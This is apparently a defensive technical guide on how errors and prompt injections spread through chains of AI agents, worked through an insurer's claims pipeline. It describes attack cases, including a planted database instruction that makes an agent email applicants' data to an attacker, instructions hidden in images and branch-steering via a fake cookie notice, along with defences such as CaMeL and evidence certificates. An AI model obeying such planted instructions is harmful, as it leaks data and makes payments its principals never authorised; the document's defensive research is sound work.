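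Low attention also can't explain every invented object. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that real and invented objects received about equal attention in the layers where LLaVA-1.5-7B attends most to the picture. When they covered the parts that had received the most attention and ran the model again, about two thirds of the invented objects disappeared. Something ambiguous in those parts had probably caused them, such as a dark, blurry rectangle that the model mistook for a phone. The rest remained, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, because the model associates microwaves with kitchens.

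Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, changed the attention weights directly to see whether a model would stop answering yes too often. In five of six tests, moving attention from the standing instructions to the user's question helped more than moving it to the image.

Attention measurements can show which tokens a model draws on and how this changes along a chain. To find the cause of an error, a tester has to change something and see whether the error goes away. Yu and colleagues made such a change by blanking out image tokens. Attention to one small group of these tokens peaks in the network's middle layers. Blanking a quarter of this group in those layers cut accuracy from 85.2% to 52.9%, about what guessing would achieve, while blanking a quarter of any other group left it at 78% or higher. Blanking the whole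 group cut accuracy to 25.3%. A model with no access to the image would still guess about half the answers correctly, so the blanking must have disrupted more than that access.

The insurer's tester can replace the photo model's report with neutral text of the same length to check whether the coordinator's error came from the added text's length or its wrong content. If the coordinator then describes the photo correctly, the content caused the error.

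### Sending image tokens along with the text

Yu and colleagues' remedy, ViF, passes the image tokens with the attention peak to the next agent along with the text. A small additional network combines these tokens with the instructions, and ViF inserts the result between the next agent's own image tokens and the text. ViF also shifts attention towards useful image tokens in the middle layers and towards the instructions in the deep layers.

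Across eight tests and four ways of connecting the agents, ViF improved average results by 2.4% to 3.8% for six models with about 7 billion parameters each. Four larger models, with up to 34 billion parameters, gained 3.6% to 4.4%. These are relative improvements averaged over tests with different scales. In a typical case, LLaVA-NeXT-7B went from 91.0% to 93.3% correct on POPE.

The researchers also measured snowballing itself, with this score:

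HS = (1/N) Σ hᵢ / (1 + exp(D/2 − dᵢ))

N is the number of agents, hᵢ is how serious GPT-5 judged an error to be on a 100-point scale, dᵢ is how far the error has travelled and D is the length of the chain. An error counts for more the further it travels, and most of the increase comes around the halfway point. ViF lowered the score by 34% to 40% but improved the answers by only 3%. The insurer should give the answers more weight than the score, because it pays according to the final decision.

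The relayed tokens, rather than ViF's additional training, probably account for most of its gain on POPE. When Yu and colleagues removed three quarters of the tokens, the gain shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7. They also tried five methods that reduce hallucinations in a single model. In the chain, these methods lowered the average results by 0.5% to 2.6% compared with using none, which supports the argument that fixing each agent separately is not enough.

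ViF slowed the smallest of the models tested for speed by 8% to 13%. It also requires access to a model's internals, so an insurer that rents a closed model can't add it. Newer models have replaced all ten in the study, so the insurer would have to measure the effect again on the models it uses.

### Words that nobody said

Speech transcription can add a different kind of error, where a model writes a fluent sentence when nobody is speaking. The best-studied case is Whisper, OpenAI's open transcription model, whose large-v3 version still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested it on recordings without speech. It wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds.

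Whisper has one part that processes sound and another that writes text. When the sound contains little evidence of speech, the second part writes phrases that were common in its training data, such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli points out that later systems can't tell these phrases from transcribed speech.

Measured rates vary widely. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports invented text in 86.9% of clips without speech, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3%. The recordings differ, and the definition of an error may differ too. For example, Zolkepli's rate for large-v3 rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts as an error.

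Errors are much rarer in recordings of people talking. In a 2024 study cited by Zolkepli, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a collection for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused longer. If the insurer had the same 1% rate on 1,000 daily calls, about ten transcripts a day would contain invented text.

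Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that some invented phrases recur, and built a filter that deletes them from finished transcripts. Training a model to stay silent when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. A version of Whisper trained on audio without speech wrote words for 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that people really say, compared with 69.8% for the original. Zolkepli therefore trained models on both empty recordings and recordings in which a synthetic voice speaks the commonly invented phrases. The best of them wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices.

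In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how transcription errors affect the next model's output. They used 272 recordings of practice consultations between doctors and actors playing patients. Whisper transcribed each recording, and a large language model turned the transcript into a medical note. The researchers then added background noise to the recordings and repeated the process with the same language model. With mild noise, such as office or traffic sounds, the share of wrong words in the transcripts rose only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 (13.6%) to 74 (27.2%).

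Errors in just a few words can cause most of the harm. One patient could climb three or four flights of stairs, but the transcript of the noisy audio read "three or four steps". Another patient said that a rash was not present, and the transcript omitted the "not". A third transcript recorded the patient as taking a diabetes drug that nobody had mentioned. Background voices were much more harmful than other noise and made at least 67% of the notes unsafe. GPT-5.2 judged the notes against a reference that doctors had checked, so the exact rates depend partly on that model.

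Jiang and colleagues also had the language model support important statements with exact quotes from the transcript, and software deleted any quote that didn't appear in it. With the loudest ambient noise, this reduced the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5%. The check can't catch an invented sentence that is already in the transcript, because the quote will match.

Giving the next model the recording itself avoids the transcript. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) compared the two designs on 1,500 questions in a synthetic Korean voice. Without noise, a model that listened directly answered 76.1% exactly right, and a similar model that read Whisper's transcript answered 72.3% exactly right. With the loudest noise, the figures were 55.5% and 45.6%.

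Transcription errors explain only part of this lead. The reading model got only 72.9% right even with the original written question, so the listening model was better at the task to begin with. The growth of the gap, from 3.8 to 9.9 percentage points, is a better estimate of what the transcript lost to noise. When Jung and Choi told the reading models that the transcript might contain errors, the results of the two large models barely changed and those of the two smaller ones got slightly worse.

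### What happens over ten hops

If each hop introduces errors into a share e of the cases that are still right, and nobody corrects them, then (1 − e)ⁿ of the cases are still right after n hops. With a 5% error rate per hop, ten hops leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of cases right. To have 95% right after ten hops, the insurer would need an error rate of about 0.5% per hop.

The result changes considerably if each hop also corrects a fifth of the cases that arrive wrong. If p is the share of cases that are correct before a hop, the share correct afterwards is 0.95p + 0.2(1 − p).

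| Hops | 5% error, no correction | 5% error, a fifth corrected | 1% error, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 82% |

A more accurate photo model helps most in a short chain like the insurer's. In a long chain, agents that catch a fifth of earlier errors help nearly as much as agents that make only a fifth as many errors themselves.

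The calculation treats every case as either right or wrong and every hop as independent. Real errors can be worse, because a false dent may lead the coordinator to suspect hidden damage and pay for an inspection as well. They can also be milder, since a wrong paint colour in the report may not affect the payment.

### Why three models may be no better than one

The insurer might try to catch errors by having three models read each photo and taking the majority answer, which is wrong only when at least two models err. If each model errs 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three err on the same photos in the same way, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

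Real models' errors fall somewhere between unrelated and identical. Suppose 5% of photos fool all three models, and they make their other errors independently. A majority vote is then wrong on about 5.8% of photos. In this example, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.47, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

That is a realistic level. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models on questions about pictures and found an average correlation of 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. On the largest test, the best single model scored 86.3% and a weighted vote of all 17 scored 86.7%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the vote was wrong. Giving each family a single vote corrected about a quarter of these cases but was somewhat less accurate on easier questions.

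A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k models are worth as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine leading models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. With φ = 0.391, the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human judges only 90.9% of the time. The tests used only text, and some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people.

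Choosing better models may not help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Most of these text-only results come from models that developers have since replaced. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

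Voting can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single model by just 0.06 percentage points. The insurer can find out whether a large or small gain is more likely by running its candidate models on a few hundred photos with known damage and counting how often they fail together. A second photo from another angle may help more than a third model, because a shadow that looks like a dent in one photo may not in the other.

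### Measuring errors in the insurer's chain

For each sampled claim, the insurer should keep the original photo and recording, along with the damage report, transcript, coordinator's notes and payment order that the systems wrote. Two employees independently list the important facts from the originals, such as which door has the damage, what the customer denied and which account number they gave. They shouldn't see the models' output first, or they may adopt its mistakes.

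The tester then scores every hop against that list, counting facts that are missing, changed or invented. Comparing each text only with the one before it would make the coordinator look perfect whenever it copied a false report, though that comparison still helps find where an error began. Errors in numbers, negations and account details need separate counts, because an overall error rate can hide them, as it did in the medical notes. The sample should also include calls with long pauses and hold music.

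Next, the tester runs the same claims through two versions of the chain. One passes only summaries, and the other also passes the original photos and recordings. Everything else stays the same, including the models. If the coordinator can't process sound, the insurer should replace it in both versions with one that can.

The tester can measure correction directly by planting one false statement in each of 100 damage reports. If the coordinator repeats 90 of the false statements when it has only the report and 55 when it also has the photo, the photo lets it correct 35 more errors. If it repeats nearly all of them either way, it is not using the photo, and sending the photo adds cost and risk without improving the decision.

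Passing on an original also passes on any attack it contains. The image tokens that ViF relays may carry the attack too. Yu and colleagues tested ViF with partly masked and mismatched pictures, but not with pictures designed to take control of an agent. Before choosing the version that passes on originals, the insurer should run its collection of hostile photos and recordings through both versions and count the unauthorised payments as well as the factual errors.

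## Keeping instructions apart from data when agents delegate

The coordinator can order payments, and it reads content that a stranger has influenced, whether it receives the customer's photo or only a report about it. Training and warnings can't reliably stop it from obeying instructions in that content, so the insurer can split its work between two models, so that the one that decides on actions never reads what the customer sent.

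### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023) described this design for a personal assistant in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can use tools. A reader, the quarantined model, processes emails, web pages and other untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, carries out the planner's instructions and passes content to the reader.

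Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the reader, stores the answer as VAR2 and, on the planner's instruction, shows VAR2 to the user. The planner receives only the names, so a command hidden in the email never reaches it. The reader may follow the command, but it has no tools, so it can only write a bad summary.

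Willison allows the planner to see the reader's answer in only one case, when the controller can check that the answer comes from a fixed list of categories. At the insurer, the planner could therefore receive "door" as the damaged part, but not a sentence about the door.

### How CaMeL tracks the data

The split does not protect the values that the reader supplies. The planner may rightly decide to send a document to a colleague, but if the reader looks up the colleague's address in an email, an attacker can supply a different one. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *CaMeLoT*.

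CaMeL's planner writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before any untrusted content arrives. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools and the reader. It labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. The insurer could have a policy that denies any payment to an account number that came from a phone call.

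Systems that track untrusted text need to keep tracking it after an agent rewords it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents paraphrase and summarise this text, which defeats traditional methods of following data through a program. CaMeL treats all output from the model that reads untrusted text as untrusted, however that output is worded.

The fixed program gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning it can take only the actions already in its plan. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the plan before it runs. The insurer could require every path to a payment to check the account number against the policy. If a plan breaks this rule, the checker returns the offending path and the planner tries again. The checker treats loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

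### A database entry that became an instruction

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested whether CaMeL's protection holds when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another. They built a system with a coordinator, a database agent, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. All three used CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both planner and reader.

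The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants' information. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the same data to an outside email address.

The database agent's planner wrote a program to query the database and return the result. The planner never received the result, so the planted instruction could not change its plan. The coordinator's planner was equally safe. Its program called the database agent, had the reader summarise the answer, and passed the summary to the notification agent.

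The attack succeeded at this last hop. The coordinator's program inserted the summary into a request for the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request. Its planner therefore wrote a program that sent both the Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

This was a case of what Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. The coordinator's interpreter had labeled the summary as tool output, but the notification agent received it as a trusted request. The researchers had set no data policies. A policy that allowed only approved email addresses would have stopped this message, but one that relied on the labels would probably have failed, because they did not carry over to the notification agent.

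### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that a system of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if any of its tools can return untrusted content, even if every agent has control-flow integrity by itself. The proof starts with an agent that uses such a tool, and it covers systems in which each agent has a single caller.

An agent may have a tool that returns untrusted text. If the agent can call another agent, some request will make it include the tool's output in an instruction to that agent. If it can only return the output to its caller, some request will make the caller include that output in its next instruction. In both cases, a planner receives untrusted text as if it were a request.

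The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough for such a request to exist. It therefore shows that at least one request is unsafe, though many others may be harmless. A coordinator that could send only fixed sentences would not meet the assumption, and the proposed remedy works in much the same way.

Protecting each agent separately still stops attacks that work only by changing the plan of the agent that reads the hostile text. OMNI-Leak, for example, failed in all five trials against CaMeL agents.

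### Separate channels for instructions and data

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named values, which the planner can use in its program but cannot read. The interpreter enforces this separation by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels, so data policies still apply to the receiving agent's use of them.

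In one test, the user asked for feedback on Dora's website, which contained a planted instruction. With ordinary CaMeL, the coordinator copied the website's text into its request to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to a third person. With multi-CaMeL, the coordinator asks the Slack agent to send "the provided content" and supplies that content as a value, so the Slack agent's planner never reads it.

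The guarantee does not yet cover shared memory, message queues or agents that communicate in loops. The insurer's claim file is a shared memory, so an agent could still later treat a note in it as an instruction.

The interpreter can also miss an indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a claim's priority to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" only if a web page reports an injury. If the page reports no injury, the priority may keep its trusted label even though the page determined its value.

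### What the protection achieves and costs

To measure attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. They divided its tools among two to four specialised agents and added a coordinator. The test has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in office work, Slack, banking and travel. They ran 949 tasks under attack for each model and setup. They also used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, without attacks. Both tests use only text.

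Each cell gives the result without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent singly, and with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, MultiAgentDojo | Tasks completed, AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% | 88.4% / 67.0% / 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% | 87.5% / 82.1% / 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% | 81.2% / 64.3% / 48.2% |
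| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% | 75.9% / 55.4% / 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% | 64.3% / 20.5% / 26.8% |

On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its results can show only the drawbacks of adding the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to the model might still succeed.

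The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% comes from only about nine successful attacks out of 4,745. All of them involved boundary laundering. This is good evidence that the two channels fix the right problem, but there were too few successful attacks to show how often the problem would occur elsewhere.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional drop in task completion under multi-CaMeL modest, which is fair for AssetOpsBench but not for MultiAgentDojo. On AssetOpsBench, the drop averaged 3.2 percentage points more than when agents were protected singly. On MultiAgentDojo, average completion was 68% without protection, 44% with agents protected singly, and 35% with multi-CaMeL. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks there with multi-CaMeL than with single-agent protection.

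The strongest models lost less. Fable 5's results are harder to interpret because the study counts 52 of the 97 harmless tasks as refused. The model completed 67 tasks without CaMeL, so it can't have refused all 52 in every setup. Of the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Most failures occurred because the planner had to finish its program before seeing any results, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows it needs one. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the caller's program continued running. Similarly, the insurer's photo model might describe the wrong photo, and the program would price that damage. The program should therefore check that each report includes the right photo's identifier.

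### Four defences for an existing chain

Some companies cannot rebuild their agents around a planner and a reader. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested four defences that can be added around existing agents. The test system processed company filings and handled only text. It had a coordinator and five specialists that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output.

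They tried 14 attack routes, with 50 hostile texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each route, they reported the highest success rate among the three models. Developers have since replaced all three models.

| Attack route | Written rules only | Signed messages | Checks at each boundary | Tools limited by role | Traffic monitoring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
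| User's input (3 routes) | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool results (4 routes) | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents (4 routes) | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the coordinator (3 routes) | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The rates in the last column average about 3.2%, so the 4.2% is probably a mistake, but the reduction is large either way. They also refined the hostile texts to get past the written rules and then kept the texts fixed, which is a more serious limitation because an attacker who knew about the four defences could adapt to them.

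A signed message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it, and receivers set unsigned messages aside. The signature proves who sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the content is harmless, and neither does the signature on an A2A agent card. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) also notes this limit.

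This makes the drop from 31% to 2.8% hard to explain. One of the four attack routes between agents is to flood the receiver with so much text that its original instructions drop out of the context. This worked in 28% of attempts, and Paul and Nandy don't list it among the attacks that signatures prevent. If it still worked as often with signatures in place, the average for the four routes would be at least 7%. The insurer should expect less protection from signatures than the 2.8% figure suggests.

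The boundary checks enforce a message's format and length and use a small model to look for instructions. They wrongly flag 2.3% of harmless content. If each claim involved five messages and the errors were independent, about 11% of claims, or 110 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims, would trigger at least one false alarm.

When tools are limited by role, software outside the model blocks any tool that an agent's job doesn't require. This stopped every observed attempt to gain extra powers, but an agent can still misuse the tools it needs. For example, the payment agent must be able to pay, so it could still make a payment it shouldn't. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a useful rule that agents should treat messages from other agents as data and never as permission. Permission comes only from a signed record that the models cannot change. The insurer's claims software, for instance, could issue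 a record that allows one payment up to a certain amount.

The traffic monitor looks for unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences of messages. It worked best against attacks that made the coordinator send work to the wrong agent. It would be less useful against the printed card with the false approval, because that attack follows the normal route from photo to payment.

### Labelling text that comes out of a picture

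*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of tracking to images. Its system labels text as untrusted as soon as a tool extracts it from an image. The software that connects agents to tools keeps its own record of where that text goes and blocks sensitive actions by any agent that has received it.

The test used 24 instructions hidden in a company logo. All of them made the unprotected system leak secrets, and 62.5% got past a keyword scanner, but none got past the labels. The agents ran on one very small model, although the blocking doesn't depend on the model.

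Yocam and colleagues then had a compromised coordinator present a genuine "trusted" label from a harmless settings file and hide that its decision came from the image. A checker that looked only at the label allowed the action. The full system blocked it because it had its own record of the coordinator receiving text from an image.

The system also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number from a scanned document. The payment went through once the system could clear that specific number, with a logged approval from a person or a policy. Almost every claim at the insurer starts with a photo, so almost every payment would need such a clearance. The protection fails if the company forgets to register an extraction tool or if an agent passes on a paraphrase outside the monitored channels.

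*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025), an earlier proposal for text and images, records a trust score for each part of an image but relies on recognising attacks. Its reported detection rate was 94%, so it missed about one attack in 17.

### A planner that cannot see the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen. It writes a program in advance, and a separate vision model gives the program the information it needs from the screen, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is open.

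The planner must therefore prepare for many situations it may never encounter. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo's text tasks. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, the split version completed 57% within five attempts but only 28% on the first.

A false observation can also send the program down the wrong branch, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to open an attacker's website. The plan already included clicking away cookie notices, so the attacker didn't need to add an instruction. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped some versions of the attack but not others, and small pixel changes fooled even a second model that checked the first.

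*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called COBRA. Its planner also sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which websites the agent may contact and which values it may send. Ordinary software checks every outgoing web request and MCP call against these limits. Branch steering and related attacks succeeded in 94.4% of tests on a standard agent, 89.5% on one with the plain split and 0% on one with COBRA.

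The zero is partly a result of the scoring, which counted an attack as successful only if it broke the limits. COBRA kept 97% of the plain split's performance on harmless tasks in this test, but performance drops more when compared with an unprotected agent. On 361 other computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% by itself and 38.8% with COBRA, with up to five attempts each.

COBRA also can't reliably enforce a limit on a price that appears on the screen but not in the outgoing request. The vision model has to read that price, and it may mistake a price in an advertisement for the real one. Similarly, software can check the amount and account number in the insurer's payment order, but a model has to assess the dent from the photo.

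### Splitting the insurer's coordinator

The insurer's photo and transcription models already have no tools, so they can serve as readers. The coordinator's new planner works only from the insurer's rules, and every caption and transcript is untrusted data.

| Information | Where it comes from | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | The insurer's rules | Whether the system may pay without an employee |
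| Account number | The policy record | Where the money goes; a new number from a call needs separate confirmation |
| Damaged part and severity | The photo model, choosing from fixed lists | Which row of the price table applies |
| Date and place of the accident | A reader that extracts them from the transcript | Whether the policy covers the accident |
| Full damage report and transcript | The photo and transcription models | Nothing automatic; employees can read them |

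The payment agent receives a fixed instruction to pay the given amount to the given account, with both supplied as values. It no longer receives the photos or a free-text reason. The printed card claiming an inspector's approval would now fail. The photo model may still copy the card's words into its report, but no planner reads the report, and the program accepts approvals and account numbers only from the insurer's own records.

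If the photo model can choose only among 20 parts and four levels of severity, it has 80 possible answers. A wrong answer can still lead to the wrong price, but 80 options are too few to carry an account number or a sentence. A customer can also exploit the system by faking a dent, which doesn't require giving the model any instructions.

The main drawback of keeping the photo from the planner is that the planner can't respond to details nobody expected. A coordinator with access to the photo might detect that it shows a different car, that the damage looks old or that an airbag has opened, and then request another picture. A planner without access needs a prepared question for each of these, and it can't catch the photo model's mistakes. A second model without tools can compare the photo with the report, but it should return only "match", "no match" or "unclear".

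The insurer has an advantage over the systems in these studies because its claims mostly follow the same steps. Employees can write and review one program for all ordinary claims, so no model has to plan how to handle each one. The photo model's lists should include "something else", an option that sends the claim to an employee. If 15% of claims went to employees, they would have 150 a day to review, and the insurer could weigh that work against the false payments it prevents.

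Notes in the claim file need their labels too. A tester can check the whole arrangement by putting a code word in a photo, a call and an old note, then checking that the word never reaches the planner or the payment agent.

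## Checking what a model says it saw or heard before acting on it

Separating the planner from the reader stops a customer's words from becoming an instruction, but the insurer still pays based on its models' output. Suppose it extends the system to repair invoices below 2,000 euros. The customer uploads a photo of the invoice, the photo model extracts the shop, the total and whether payment is due, and the claims program orders the transfer. A forged invoice for 1,900 euros doesn't need to contain any instructions, because the program pays if the photo model's output lists that amount as due.

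The model can also cause the same result by mistake, for example by reading 190.00 euros as 1,900 or overlooking a stamp that says "paid". *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) also lists faulty equipment, such as a distorted camera lens, as a cause of false perceptions. A filter that searches for injected instructions finds nothing in these invoices because they contain none.

### From a false perception to an authorised payment

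*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) calls this problem hallucination-to-action conversion. It occurs when an unsupported claim fulfils, replaces or hides a condition that an action requires, and so changes what the agent does. The model may have invented the claim or taken it from an attacker's content.

Only some facts on the invoice matter for the payment, such as the account number but not the letterhead colour. A fact matters if changing it alone, with the user's instruction and the company's rules kept the same, would change the right decision. The photo model can therefore misread much of the invoice without any loss to the insurer, or misread one digit and cause a false payment.

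Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called evidence-carrying agents, in which the model can suggest an action but can't itself confirm the facts behind it. Developers first list the facts that each kind of action depends on. Before a click, for example, the button must exist at that position, match the user's task and come from a safe source. Before an email is sent, the recipient must be trustworthy, the user must have intended the content, and the rules must permit the attachment.

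Narrow checkers then examine the original page or file instead of the model's description of it. The study used three, one each for a web page's code, the text in its screenshot, and its accessibility tree, a description of the page's buttons and text that browsers prepare for screen readers. If a checker can confirm a fact, it issues a certificate recording the value, where it appeared, which checker confirmed it and when, the level of confidence, and how far to trust the source. A certificate can confirm that the customer's photo contains the words "1,900 euros" and still label them as untrusted, so they don't count as proof of a debt.

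Finally, ordinary software applies a fixed rule to allow the action, block it or ask the user. It allows the action only if every fact on the list has a certificate with enough confidence and trust. It asks the user if evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or if required information about the source is missing. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the insurer should block the automatic payment in both cases and give the claim to an employee. Like CaMeL, this design tracks where a value came from, but it also requires something other than the model to confirm the value.

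For the invoice, the list might look like this:

| Fact | Checker | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop issued this invoice | Software looks up the invoice number in the shop's system | The shop |
| The total is correct | Text-reading software compares the photo with the shop's system | The shop |
| The account belongs to the shop | Software compares it with the insurer's list of approved shops | Someone who can edit the list |
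| Nobody has paid the invoice yet | Software searches the insurer's payment records | Someone who can edit the records |
| The repair fits the reported damage | A model without tools compares the invoice with the damage photos | The customer |

No narrow checker can verify the last fact, because a model or an employee has to judge whether a new door was necessary. If a model makes that judgment, its certificate deserves less trust than the others.

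### How much risk remains

Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit for the chance that an unsupported claim gets an action approved:

Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

The first term, δ_schema, is the chance that the list lacks a condition it should contain. The second, δ_impl, is the chance that a software flaw lets the action bypass the rule. Each ε_p is the chance that the checkers approve a particular fact without support, and the sum covers all such facts in the proposed action.

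Suppose, using invented rates, that the list is incomplete in 0.5% of cases and a software bypass occurs in 0.1%. The checkers wrongly approve a false total 1% of the time and a false account number 2% of the time. For an invoice with both facts false, the chance of at least one of these failures is at most 0.5% + 0.1% + 1% + 2% = 3.6%. This limit holds even when the failures tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their chances.

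The limit is also higher than it needs to be. The rule requires a certificate for every fact, so if the total and the account number are both false, the checkers must wrongly approve both. That can happen at most 1% of the time, the smaller of the two rates, which lowers the limit to 1.6%. If only the account number is false, the limit is 2.6%.

The first term may be the largest in practice. When GPT-5.4 wrote the lists of conditions for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of the 50 conditions that experts had named, or 88% under a looser comparison. Testing the lists with attacks raised the looser figure to 96%, and experts supplied the rest. The final 100% means only that the lists matched the experts' own, which may be incomplete. The insurer's employees should write the list for payments themselves.

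### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues attacked the checkers directly, and 15% of 1,500 attacks got past the rule. They then made four repairs, including detecting letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones and comparing the accessibility tree with the page's code. None of 1,700 attacks succeeded after the repairs. Four of the five kinds of attack on the accessibility tree still fooled its checker every time, so blocking them all depended on combining the checkers.

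The researchers tested for the same weaknesses they had already found and repaired, so the zero is good evidence that the repairs work but weak evidence about new kinds of attack. A separate test of a simpler checker, which read data fields instead of the full page, shows how much can depend on an untested assumption. None of 493 attempts to fool it by changing the content worked, but removing or renaming the fields worked in 428 of 600 attempts. An attacker would need access to the company's own data systems to remove or rename the fields.

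In 200 complete tasks, the agent carried out none of the 140 unsafe actions and finished all 60 harmless ones. In 120 browser tasks, it carried out none of the 85 unsafe actions, completed 30 of the 35 harmless ones, and referred the other five to the user. With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe actions could still be as high as about 2.7% for the complete tasks and 4.3% for the browser tasks.

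In 500 recorded tasks, models made 1,103 unsupported claims about facts that mattered. When written safety instructions were the only defence, 49.6% of these claims led to unsafe actions, compared with none under the certificate rule.

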